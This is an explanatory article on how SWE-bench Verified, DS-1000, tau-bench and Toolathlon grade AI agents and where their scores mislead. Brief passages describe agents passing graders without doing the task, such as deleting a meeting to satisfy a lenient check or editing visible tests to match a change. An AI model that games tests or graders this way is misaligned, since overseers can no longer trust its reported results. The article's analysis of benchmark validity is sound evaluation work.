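# What SWE-bench Verified, Toolathlon, DS-1000 and tau-bench measure, and where their scores mislead

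## Agents, scaffolds and what a benchmark score claims

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether a system has completed each one. The system's score is usually the share of tasks it completes. Developers publish scores when they release a new model, and others cite them as evidence of what the model can do.

Four benchmarks often appear in claims about AI agents, which are systems that carry out work as well as answering questions. *DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,000 small data science problems, each of which a model solves by writing a few lines of Python. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) presents 500 tasks in which a model must repair a reported problem in existing software. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) puts the model in the place of a customer service worker who has to follow a written policy. *The Tool Decathlon*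 (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents Toolathlon, whose tasks mostly run across several applications. In one task, the agent collects homework from an email inbox, runs it and enters the marks in a course system.

### From model to agent

A language model is a program that receives text and produces text. It cannot open a file or change a booking on its own. An agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, known as a tool call. The software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next request. A tool call that changes the state of a database or an application, rather than only reading information, is a write action.

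The software around the model is the scaffold, which some developers call a harness. It gives the model its standing instructions and tools, controls how much of the earlier results the model can still see, and limits the length of a run.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move Thursday's team meeting to Friday at ten and to let everyone know. The scaffold passes this request to the model, along with descriptions of three tools: one reads the calendar, one changes an entry and one sends email. The run might go like this:

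1. The model calls the reading tool. The calendar returns the meeting, its room and its five attendees.
2. The model calls the changing tool with the new time. The calendar returns an error, because another team has the room on Friday at ten.
3. The model calls the reading tool again and finds a free room.
4. The model changes the entry to the new time and the new room.
5. The model emails the five attendees.
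6. The model sends the user a message to confirm the change.

Each of these six steps is a turn, in which the model either calls a tool or sends a message. The trajectory is the full record of the turns.

Agent runs are harder to evaluate than plain text answers. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that an agent often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on a single task and can get stuck in a loop.

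The scaffold also affects the result. If the scaffold in the example had stopped the run after four turns, the same model would have failed, because nobody would have heard about the new time. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently, lists the prompt, the sampling settings and the set of tools among the things that change with the scaffold in *Why benchmarking is hard*. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* concludes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

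A statement such as "this model scores 70% on SWE-bench Verified" therefore means that the model, in a particular scaffold and at particular settings, passed the benchmark's grader on 70% of the tasks, averaged over some number of attempts.

Two published scores often reflect different scaffolds as well as different models. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier work on nine agent benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had run the same scaffold with four or more of the models they were studying. SWE-bench's main leaderboard for the Verified tasks mixes simple agent loops with systems that retrieve relevant code first and systems that make several attempts and review them. Its maintainers offer a separate view for comparing the language models themselves. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) draws on 29,923 runs from the leaderboard that Kapoor and colleagues started, covering 54 models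 and 13 scaffolds, but many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are still missing because runs are expensive.

### What makes a task long-horizon

A long-horizon task takes many turns that depend on earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil the result. Even in the short meeting example, if the model misreads the list of attendees in the first turn, it sends the email in the fifth to the wrong people.

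*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple calculation of how success falls with task length. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and the model never repairs an error, its chance of completing t steps is p^t. At 99% per step, the model completes 82% of 20-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks.

Under the same assumptions, the model succeeds half the time on tasks of about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show in a test of single steps, makes this length ten times greater.

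Real models can do worse or better than these assumptions predict. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, except in models that reason at length before answering. Agents can also recover from errors, as the one in the example does when it finds the room taken. The formula explains why length matters, but it predicts the outcome of any particular task poorly.

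Yao and colleagues allowed at most 30 agent actions per tau-bench task. Toolathlon tasks take about 20 turns on average, and Li and colleagues set the limit at 100.

### Grading by execution

There are two broad ways to grade a model's output. One is to judge the text, by measuring how closely it resembles a reference answer or by having a person or another model read it. The other is to run the code or inspect the state of the environment after the agent finishes.

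How closely a program's text resembles a correct solution is a poor guide to whether it works. BLEU, a machine-translation metric, counts the short sequences of words that two texts share. Programs that do the same thing can share very little text, and writing "min" in place of "max" can make a program wrong while leaving its text nearly identical to the correct one. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, checked this on solutions by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. The BLEU scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped so much that a better score need not mean more working programs. They graded with unit tests instead, which run the code on known inputs and check the results. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same objection to text overlap.

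A grader can check the work of an agent that uses applications by looking at the final state, which is the equivalent of running the code. In Anthropic's example, an agent finishes by telling the customer that it has booked the flight, but the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the meeting example, this kind of grader would check the calendar entry and the sent emails and ignore the confirmation message.

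Anthropic describes graders written as code as fast, cheap and reproducible, but liable to reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. A language model acting as judge handles open-ended work better, but its verdicts can vary from run to run and people need to check them. Li and colleagues chose scripts with fixed rules for Toolathlon because they consider them more reliable than model judges.

All four benchmarks grade mainly by execution, but two also check some text. In about a fifth of DS-1000 problems, the code must contain or avoid particular functions or keywords. In tau-bench, when a customer asks for a fact such as a price, the agent's messages must include it.

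### Task validity and outcome validity

Execution gives a definite verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong, or right about the wrong thing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, separate two conditions that a benchmark has to meet:

- task validity: an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill that the benchmark is there to measure;
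- outcome validity: the grader reports success if and only if the agent has done the task.

The first condition connects the skill to success at the task, and the second connects that success to the grade. A score is good evidence of the skill only when both hold.

A benchmark task lacks validity if an agent can pass it without the skill it is meant to test. Suppose a task is meant to test whether an agent can find a meeting time that suits five people, but all five calendars happen to be empty every Friday. An agent picks Friday at ten without opening any of the calendars. The grader correctly reports success because the time suits everyone, but the agent has not shown the skill.

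Outcome validity can fail even when the task is fair. Suppose the calendars are realistic, but the grader checks only that the meeting no longer appears on Thursday. An agent that deletes the meeting would pass without doing the task.

Each definition runs in both directions, so a benchmark can also violate either one to the agent's disadvantage. If the makers forget to connect the email tool, no agent can notify the attendees. If the grader requires wording in the calendar entry that the request never mentioned, it will reject good work. Shortcuts and lenient graders raise a score, while impossible tasks and overly strict graders lower it. One benchmark can contain all of these faults, so a plausible total doesn't prove that the individual verdicts are sound. Zhu and colleagues found serious faults in benchmarks that major developers use, including tau-bench and SWE-bench Verified.

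### One attempt or several

The same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In tau-bench the customer's words vary as well. Evaluators therefore often run each task several times, and they report the results in three ways:

- pass@1 is the average share of tasks that the agent solves in a single attempt (tau-bench writes it pass^1);
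- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks;
- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks.

Chen and colleagues supplied the usual estimator for pass@k, and Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with tau-bench. Suppose an evaluator runs a task n times and c of the trials succeed. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways of choosing b items from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. Then, for any k up to n:

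pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − the average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in six of eight trials on one task, its single-attempt rate, pass@1, is 6/8, or 0.75. There are 70 ways to pick four of the eight trials, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21. Only two trials failed, so every pick of four includes at least one success, and pass@4 is 1. That is an estimate from eight trials, and four failures in a row could still happen.

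Raising the single-attempt rate to the fourth power instead of counting would give 0.32 here, not 0.21. This shortcut for pass^k is biased and tends to give too high a result, because the evaluator knows the rate only from a limited number of trials. Chen and colleagues showed that the corresponding shortcut for pass@k is biased for the same reason.

A reader also can't work out pass^k or pass@k from a published pass@1. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 0.5, and so does an agent that solves every task half the time. The first agent's pass^4 and pass@4 are both 0.5, while the second agent's are about 0.06 and 0.94.

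The relevant figure depends on the use. pass@k suits work in which one success is enough and somebody can recognise it. Chen and colleagues note that it amounts to letting an oracle that knows the tests choose the best attempt. A customer who needs a booking changed doesn't benefit if other attempts would have gone better. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for that kind of service, and the agents they tested did much worse on it than on single attempts.

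### The four benchmarks compared

In DS-1000, the model receives a problem, returns one piece of code and never sees what happens when the code runs, so the benchmark tests short code generation rather than long-horizon agents. In SWE-bench Verified, the amount of interaction depends on the scaffold, since a system may explore the code over many turns or submit a repair after a single retrieval step. The tasks in tau-bench and Toolathlon require interaction.

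| | DS-1000 | SWE-bench Verified | tau-bench | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2022 | 2024 | 2024 (conference paper 2025) | 2025 |
| Number of tasks | 1,000 | 500 | 165 (115 retail, 50 airline) | 108 |
| What the model receives | A problem description and code with a gap to fill | The text of a reported issue and access to the code base | A written policy, database tools and the customer's messages | A short, often vague request and tools for the relevant applications |
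| Does it interact? | No | Usually, depending on the scaffold | Yes | Yes |
| Who or what answers it | Nobody | The code base and the programs that the agent runs | A language model playing the customer, and a database | Applications, mostly through MCP servers (programs that offer an application's functions as tools) |
| How it is graded | Test cases, plus rules on functions or keywords in some problems | Hidden tests: the repair must work and must not break other functions | Comparison of the final database with the correct one, plus a check for required facts in the messages | A separate script for each task, which checks the final state |

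## DS-1000: filling in a few lines of data science code

DS-1000 is the oldest of the four benchmarks and has the shortest tasks. Each problem is based on a question from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask one another for help.

The problems cover seven Python libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. NumPy and SciPy handle numerical arrays and scientific calculations, Pandas handles tables, and Matplotlib draws charts. Scikit-learn, TensorFlow and PyTorch are for machine learning.

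### From 451 questions to 1,000 problems

Lai and colleagues drew a pool of 4,500 popular questions, each with at least one vote, 1,000 views and an accepted answer. They scored each question on criteria such as whether it was clear, useful in practice and possible to test. They removed more than half because those questions asked for an explanation instead of code, and ended up keeping 451.

A computer can rarely run a StackOverflow question as written, so the researchers added missing import statements, defined the variables that the question mentioned and specified which variable should hold the answer. Matplotlib questions often relied on a picture, and the researchers rewrote those in words. They took the reference solutions from highly rated replies and corrected them where necessary. For example, one person wanted the columns of a table whose names contained "spike" but were not exactly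 "spike", and the most popular reply did not exclude the exact match.

Since the original answers are public, a model may have seen them in training. Lai and colleagues therefore wrote altered versions of many questions, and Codex-002, the strongest model they tested, did score lower on these. The full set consists of:

- 451 original problems;
- 152 surface changes, which alter the wording, the example data or the code context but leave the task the same;
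- 235 changes of meaning, which need a different solution of similar difficulty, such as adding the exponential of each column to a table instead of its inverse;
- 162 harder rewrites, which combine several changes or add a demand, such as interpreting the result of a statistical test as well as running it.

A DS-1000 score therefore rests on fewer independent measurements than there are problems. A model that doesn't know the relevant function may fail an original problem and all of its variants.

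Five of the researchers spent about 1,200 hours on the work, and at least three people reviewed each problem. They also fixed the version of each library, because a line of code can work in one version and fail in another. The set-up can still be difficult to reproduce. *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) kept only 929 problems because the reference code failed on the rest, due to either errors in the benchmark or problems with the paper's own environment.

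### One problem, from question to verdict

One NumPy problem concerns random numbers from a log-uniform distribution, in which the logarithms of the numbers are spread evenly over a range. The model receives three things:

- The description. The user knows a function for ordinary uniform numbers but can't find one for this distribution, and wants n samples between a minimum and a maximum.
- The code context. It imports NumPy and sets the minimum to 1, the maximum to e (about 2.718) and n to 10,000.
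- The gap. A marker shows where the missing code belongs. The program then prints a variable named "result", so the model's code has to store its answer under that name.

The reference solution is a single call to SciPy's log-uniform generator. The model can solve the problem in another way, and this line, which uses only NumPy, is also correct:

`result = np.exp(np.random.uniform(np.log(min), np.log(max), n))`

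The grader runs the code and first checks that the result has the right number of values. Because random numbers differ on every run, it then draws a second sample with the reference solution and compares the two samples using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. At each point in the range, the test compares the share of each sample that lies below that point. The model's answer passes if the two shares never differ by more than 0.1.

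The limit is just tight enough to reject the obvious mistake of using ordinary uniform numbers. The expected share of numbers below x is ln(x) for log-uniform numbers and (x − 1)/(e − 1) for uniform ones. These shares differ most at x = e − 1, where they are 0.541 and 0.418, a difference of about 0.123.

The last check is on the text of the code, which must not contain a "for" or "while" loop. A program that drew the 10,000 numbers one at a time in a loop would produce the right values and still fail. The rule is reasonable because operations on whole arrays are much faster and are the normal way to use NumPy, but the question doesn't mention loops.

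This problem has only one test case, which uses the same range as the example the model sees. Code that ignored the variables and always sampled between 1 and e would pass.

Rules that forbid or require particular functions or keywords apply to 19.4% of the problems. In one SciPy problem, for example, the user wants to remove the diagonal of a sparse matrix (one that normally stores only its non-zero entries) without converting it to an ordinary matrix and back. The grader rejects any code that calls the conversion functions. It also counts the stored entries, because a matrix can have the right values and still store unnecessary zeros.

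For Matplotlib problems, which have no such rules, the grader compares the model's chart with the reference chart. If the images differ, it checks the properties the problem specified, such as the colour of the grid lines.

### Why "file-level code generation" is the wrong label

In DS-1000, the model fills in a short snippet inside about nine lines of code that it is given. The reference solution averages 3.6 lines, and the average problem has 1.6 test cases. People sometimes describe the benchmark as a test of file-level code generation, but "snippet completion" is more accurate because the model doesn't write a whole program file.

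The problem descriptions average 140 words, which is more than the model has to write. Many include code that doesn't work, an error message or an example of the desired output. Passing therefore depends on reading the description closely as well as knowing the library. Lai and colleagues describe a user who wants to remove zeros and adjacent duplicates from an array. The user explains that NumPy's "unique" function won't work because it removes every duplicate and keeps the zero, but Codex-002 used it anyway.

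DS-1000 doesn't test several other skills that programmers need. The model never has to find the right file, because the prompt already contains the relevant code. The original format also gives no feedback, so a model that would have detected its mistake by running the code once gets the same zero as one that wouldn't have.

### First results and differences between libraries

Lai and colleagues tested five models in 2022, sampling 40 answers per problem. The average pass@1 ranged from 7.4% for InCoder-6B, a small open model, to 43.3% for OpenAI's Codex-002. These scores are out of date, but the breakdown by library still helps explain what the total score contains.

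| Library | Problems | Average lines in the reference solution | Problems with a rule on functions or keywords | Codex-002 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 291 | 5.4 | 12.0% | 30.1% |
| NumPy | 220 | 2.5 | 36.4% | 46.5% |
| Matplotlib | 155 | 3.0 | 0% | 57.0% |
| Scikit-learn | 115 | 3.3 | 27.8% | 53.7% |
| SciPy | 106 | 3.1 | 17.9% | 34.8% |
| PyTorch | 68 | 2.1 | 27.9% | 47.7% |
| TensorFlow | 45 | 4.1 | 20.0% | 53.4% |

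Codex-002 did worst on Pandas, which has the most problems and the longest solutions. If each library counted equally, the model's overall score would rise from 43.3% to 46.2%. Solution length can't fully explain the differences between libraries, because Codex-002 did much better on TensorFlow than on SciPy even though the TensorFlow solutions are longer.

The mix of libraries matters even more for a weak model. InCoder-6B scored 28.3% on Matplotlib and below 5% on every other library. Matplotlib problems make up less than a sixth of the benchmark but about 60% of the problems the model solved.

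Scores from before and after April 2024 are not quite comparable, because that month the maintainers released a simplified version with newer libraries and removed the format in which the model sees code on both sides of the gap. Codex-002 got its 43.3% in that format. It scores 38.8% on the simplified version, according to the project's documentation as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *DS-1000 Data Science Code Generation*.

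### DSCodeBench: longer solutions and more tests

*DSCodeBench*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper by Ouyang, Huang and colleagues, argues that DS-1000's solutions are short one-off snippets, unlike the code in real projects. It also argues that the tests are too few to cover how a program behaves, and that the problem descriptions are too inconsistent in format to make the expected behaviour clear. The benchmark it proposes has the same number of problems as DS-1000 but is larger in most other respects.

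| | DS-1000 | DSCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Source | StackOverflow questions | Code from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects |
| Libraries | 7 | 10 (adds Seaborn, Keras and LightGBM) |
| Average words in the description | 140 | 474 |
| Average lines in the reference solution | 3.6 | 22.5 |
| Average test cases per problem | 1.6 | 200 |
| GPT-4o pass@1, as Ouyang and colleagues measured it | 45.1% | 39.2% |

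To build it, Ouyang and colleagues searched GitHub using lines from DS-1000's reference solutions and from StackOverflow answers, which produced 807,198 candidate pieces of code. They turned the candidates into standalone functions and discarded those that failed to run, made fewer than three library calls or came from little-used projects. For each remaining function, a language model wrote most of the problem description and a program to generate test inputs. Four of the researchers checked and edited the final 1,000 problems.

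Their results support the case for more tests. On about 105 of the 1,000 problems, GPT-4o's code passed some of the 200 tests but not all. With only one or two tests per problem, some of that code would have counted as correct. But when Lai and colleagues reviewed a sample of Codex-002's answers by hand, only 1.8% of those that had passed were wrong, so a short solution may not need hundreds of tests. Even 200 tests can mislead, because their expected outputs come from running the GitHub function itself, which the researchers assumed to be correct. If the function still has a bug, its wrong output counts as correct.

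It is less clear that DSCodeBench is more realistic. Its code is closer to what programmers write in real projects, but its descriptions typically give the function's inputs and outputs and then set out its logic in numbered steps, which leaves the model less to work out. DS-1000's questions came from people who had a problem and often explained it untidily. Working out what they want is part of the job, and DSCodeBench tests less of it.

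Ouyang and colleagues also argue that DSCodeBench is more reliable than DS-1000 because larger models score higher on it, which they did not always do on DS-1000. In their runs, the 33-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, an open Chinese model, scored 13.6% on DS-1000, while a version one-fifth its size scored 17.2%. This evidence is weak. The leaderboard that DS-1000's maintainers run, *DS1000*, gives the larger model 45.4%. Ouyang and colleagues say that models often returned empty or badly structured answers to DS-1000's prompts, so the odd ranking probably has more to do with the prompt format than with the problems.

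The set-up also affects results on charts. Matplotlib was the easiest library for Codex-002 on DS-1000. On DSCodeBench, GPT-4o passed only 21% of the Matplotlib problems, its second-lowest result for any library. DSCodeBench requires the model's chart to reach a set level of similarity to the reference chart, whereas DS-1000 can accept a different-looking chart that has the properties the user asked for.

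The DSCodeBench paper tested ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o did best. The paper concludes that models have a lot of room to improve, but the ones it tested are now more than two years old, so its results don't show how hard the benchmark is for current models.

### Scores for current models

Model developers appear to have stopped reporting DS-1000 scores, with none found in their reports for new models in 2025 or 2026. In December 2025, the maintainers' leaderboard still listed no model newer than 2024, and GPT-4o was at the top with 59.9%.

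DS-1000 is now used mainly as part of a larger suite. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) combines 11 benchmarks, including DS-1000, to evaluate agents for scientific research. It sets aside 100 of the DS-1000 problems for development and uses the other 900 for the test. It also gives the agent a computational notebook where it can run Python code and see the output. This changes what a pass means, because the agent can try out an answer and correct it before submitting, though it cannot see the grader's tests.

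*Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (Borthwick, 2026) reproduces the AstaBench leaderboard for DS-1000 as of November 20, 2026. GPT-5 scored 78.0%, GPT-5.5 84.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.9%, all in a simple agent loop called ReAct. An agent produced by Borthwick's own optimisation system scored highest, at 87.3%. The agent has models from three companies write an answer each, runs all three answers and accepts the output that most of them produce. If they disagree, it consults more models. This costs about five cents per problem.

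Another of Borthwick's agents is closer to the original format. It usually makes a single call to GPT-5.4, without running the code, and then fixes the answer's format using set rules. It scored 73.7% at 0.2 cents per problem, while GPT-5.4 in the ReAct loop scored 83.8% at 4.4 cents. The two set-ups differ in more than the use of the notebook, so the ten-point gap can't be attributed to feedback alone. But the lower score still shows that a current model can solve nearly three-quarters of these problems without running any code. Codex-002 solved fewer than half that way.

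## SWE-bench Verified: repairing an issue in a real code repository

In SWE-bench Verified, the model gets a whole software project, often with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and has to find the fault before it can repair it. A DS-1000 prompt, by contrast, already contains the few relevant lines.

Each project has a repository on GitHub that holds its code and a record of earlier versions. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

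### From pull request to task

The 500 Verified tasks are a selection from an older benchmark, SWE-bench. To build the original, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and narrowed them down in two stages:

1. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files. This left 11,407 candidates.
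2. They ran the tests on each candidate before and after the human fix, and kept it only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They dropped candidates that wouldn't install or run. They also dropped those whose tests used a function or class that the fix itself introduced, because a model would have to guess its name. This left 2,294 tasks.

The researchers split the changes in each pull request by file name. Changes to test files supply the hidden tests, and the rest form the gold patch, the human developers' own fix. The model receives only the issue's title and text and the code as it stood before the fix.

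To grade an attempt, a program restores the old code, adds the developers' tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. Two groups of tests count:

- fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, check whether the model fixed the reported problem;
- pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the human fix, check whether the model broke something that used to work.

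The patch gets credit only if it passes every test in both groups. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of one fail-to-pass test and 50 pass-to-pass tests per Verified task.

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) point out that the grader runs only the test files that the developers changed in the pull request. A patch can therefore break something elsewhere in the project and still pass.

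### One task, from issue to verdict

One of the simplest tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported that Django accepts usernames it should reject. Two checks, one for plain English letters and one for letters in any script, use this pattern:

`^[\w.@+-]+$`

The square brackets list the permitted characters, `^` marks the start of the text and `$` marks the end. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so "joe" followed by a line break counts as a valid username. Grosse named the file containing the two checks and suggested a new pattern, `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`, in which `\Z` matches only at the very end.

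An agent can open that file, change the two patterns and try a username with a line break to see whether Django now rejects it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the gold patch, which changes only `$` to `\Z` on two lines. The programmer had worked out during review that `^` and `\A` do the same thing here. The model isn't given that discussion, but it doesn't need it, since both versions behave identically.

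Debian's *test_validators.py*, a copy of the tests from a later Django release, has one test for each check. Each test contains a list of names that Django must accept, such as "joe", and a list that it must reject, such as "o'connell". The second list now ends with a name followed by a line break. Different patches would fare as follows:

- With no change to the code, both tests fail, because Django accepts the name with the line break.
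- With the gold patch or Grosse's pattern, both tests pass.
- If the model corrects only one of the two checks, the other test still fails and the model gets no credit.
- If the model fixes the line break but stops Django accepting accented letters, the test for letters in any script fails, because "René" must remain valid.

This issue practically contains its own solution, which is not unusual. In an earlier analysis of SWE-bench, Aleithan and colleagues called such hints solution leaks. Brand and Denain disagree, because real bug reports often suggest a fix and many projects ask for one. The task is realistic, but passing it takes little diagnosis. A model may even pass without diagnosing the bug, since OpenAI found that Gemini 3 Flash could recall details of this fix from the task's ID alone.

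### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, and found that some tasks were close to impossible for reasons unrelated to skill. In one, a Scikit-learn user reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting and asks whether they have missed something. The hidden test requires the function to warn that the setting will be removed, in the exact words the developers agreed on in the pull request, which the model can't see.

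OpenAI therefore had 93 developers with Python experience review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Each developer first passed a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. The reviewers weren't necessarily experts in the 12 projects, but they had time to get to know the code. Each task received separate ratings from three reviewers.

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told reviewers to judge the issue from its text alone and not to read the discussion below it. They then compared the hidden tests with the issue. They answered two main questions on a scale from 0 to 3:

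| Rating | Is the issue clear enough to attempt? | Would the tests pass every reasonable solution? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes, the requirements are clear | Yes |
| 1 | It has gaps, but a sensible reading exists | Mostly, though they may reject unusual solutions |
| 2 | It is vague, and the right result is uncertain | They may reject some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand | They are too narrow or too broad, or test something else |

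OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three reviewers gave it a rating of 2 or 3 or reported another serious problem. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In total, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks. It accepted that this rule would discard some sound tasks so that it could be more confident in the rest.

About 539 tasks passed the review. To cut these to 500, OpenAI kept as many as possible of those that reviewers expected to take more than an hour and chose the rest at random. Only 45 of these longer tasks are in the Verified set, although reviewers had put about 22% of the 1,699 tasks, or roughly 377, above an hour. So about one in eight of the longer tasks passed, compared with more than a third of the shorter ones. A large change is probably harder to describe fully and to test fairly, so removing unfair tasks also removes much of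 the longer work.

The review was also better suited to finding unfair tests than weak ones. Reviewers had to rate every task on whether its tests might reject correct solutions. They could use "other issues" to report tests that would accept a wrong solution, but they didn't have to rate every task for this.

### How long the fixes take

Reviewers also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the code. The estimates cover understanding the problem, finding a solution and writing it. The table combines Ma and colleagues' counts of these estimates with Brand and Denain's figures for gold patch size.

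| Estimated time | Tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | Not given |

OpenAI's announcement lists 196 tasks in the first group, a difference too small to matter. On either count, about nine in ten tasks should take less than an hour.

These are guesses by people who didn't do the work, and they may be too low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had engineers make six of the fixes. Four were estimated at under 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain caution that six tasks are too few for firm conclusions and that METR didn't specify how well the engineers knew the code. OpenAI expected a typical engineer to fail some of the tasks, so 100% is not the human baseline.

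### The first scores and the scaffolds behind them

The first models tested on the original SWE-bench, in 2023, wrote each patch in one go instead of working as agents. A search program gave them files that shared words with the issue. Claude 2 did best and solved 1.96% of the tasks. Part of the problem was the search, which at one common length limit missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. Even when Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the human developers had changed, it solved only 4.8%. In the search set-up, more than half of its patches were too badly formed for the grader to apply.

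By August 2024, the best systems solved 20% of the tasks in the original benchmark. For the launch of the Verified set, OpenAI ran GPT-4o once in each of several open-source scaffolds. The best result on this agent benchmark came from Agentless, a scaffold that takes the model through a fixed series of steps instead of letting it choose what to do next. With Agentless, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the Verified tasks, compared with 16% of the original ones.

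The Verified tasks are easier on average, which could explain some of the improvement. But OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks with similar time estimates, most clearly in the two shortest groups. This suggests that removing impossible tasks also raised scores.

Current models do far better. Ma and colleagues reported in September 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of the Verified tasks without extra help.

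According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, a model in a 2026 run works in a simple loop in which it can run commands and read and edit files. It has no internet access, and Epoch AI deletes any repository history from after the issue, because that history contains the human fix. The prompt also tells the model not to alter the tests. Otherwise the model might rename a function and update the visible tests to match, and the hidden tests would fail because they still use the old name.

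Some evaluators run fewer than the full 500 tasks. Epoch AI uses 484, because the other 16 don't run reliably on its systems, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. The effect is usually small. For example, leaving out Epoch AI's 16 excluded tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard by 0.1 percentage points.

### Which projects and which kinds of fix

Almost half of the tasks come from a single project.

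| Project | What it is for | Tasks in SWE-bench | Tasks in Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | Building web applications | 850 | 231 |
| SymPy | Algebra | 386 | 75 |
| Sphinx | Creating documentation | 187 | 44 |
| Matplotlib | Drawing charts | 184 | 34 |
| Scikit-learn | Machine learning | 229 | 32 |
| Astropy | Astronomy | 95 | 22 |
| xarray | Labelled arrays of data | 110 | 22 |
| pytest | Testing code | 119 | 19 |
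| Pylint | Checking code for errors | 57 | 10 |
| Requests | Sending web requests | 44 | 8 |
| seaborn | Statistical charts | 22 | 2 |
| Flask | Small web applications | 11 | 1 |

Django tasks make up 46% of the Verified set, up from 37% in the original benchmark, so the total score depends heavily on one framework. The results for the smallest projects mean little on their own because they have so few tasks, with Flask accounting for only 0.2% of the set.

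The median gold patch changes seven lines, and 429 of the 500 patches stay within one file. That isn't much more code than a typical DS-1000 solution, but here the model must first find the code to change, with only the issue to guide it. A typical project in the original SWE-bench has about 1,900 files and 400,000 lines. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) reports that Verified issues average 189 words.

Jimenez and colleagues' selection method favours small repairs. Brand and Denain explain that a merged pull request with its own tests is more likely to fix a small, isolated bug. They cite an Amazon analysis that classified 87% of the Verified tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does.

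This mix probably raises scores. *RealSWE* (2026) combines tasks from the Verified set and from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger changes. Every model it tested did worse on feature requests than on bug fixes. The feature requests also needed larger patches, averaging 187 lines compared with 82, so the type of work may not be the only reason.

Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and the oldest were about 12 years old when Brand and Denain wrote their review in 2025. Some concern the move from Python 2 to Python 3. Jimenez and colleagues planned to add new issues over time, but the Verified set has stayed fixed, so it includes nothing from after 2023.

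### What a pass shows

A model that passes a task has found the right code in a large Python project and changed it so that the developers' tests pass. In most cases the change is small and the issue describes the problem clearly. Brand and Denain conclude that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories on their own. They are less sure that the skill extends to private code, because these 12 projects are public and models have very likely seen them in training.

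The benchmark contains little design work, because the model usually repairs a program whose structure other people have already decided.

SWE-bench Verified also avoids unclear requirements, because OpenAI removed the tasks that had them. Removing them was fair, since the model can't ask the person who reported the issue what they meant. But much of a programmer's work is finding out what somebody wants, and a high score is not evidence of that skill.

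Nobody reviews the model's patch either. Jimenez and colleagues warned from the start that generated code can pass the tests and still be less thorough, efficient or readable than a human solution. METR (2026) found that project maintainers would refuse to merge many passing patches.

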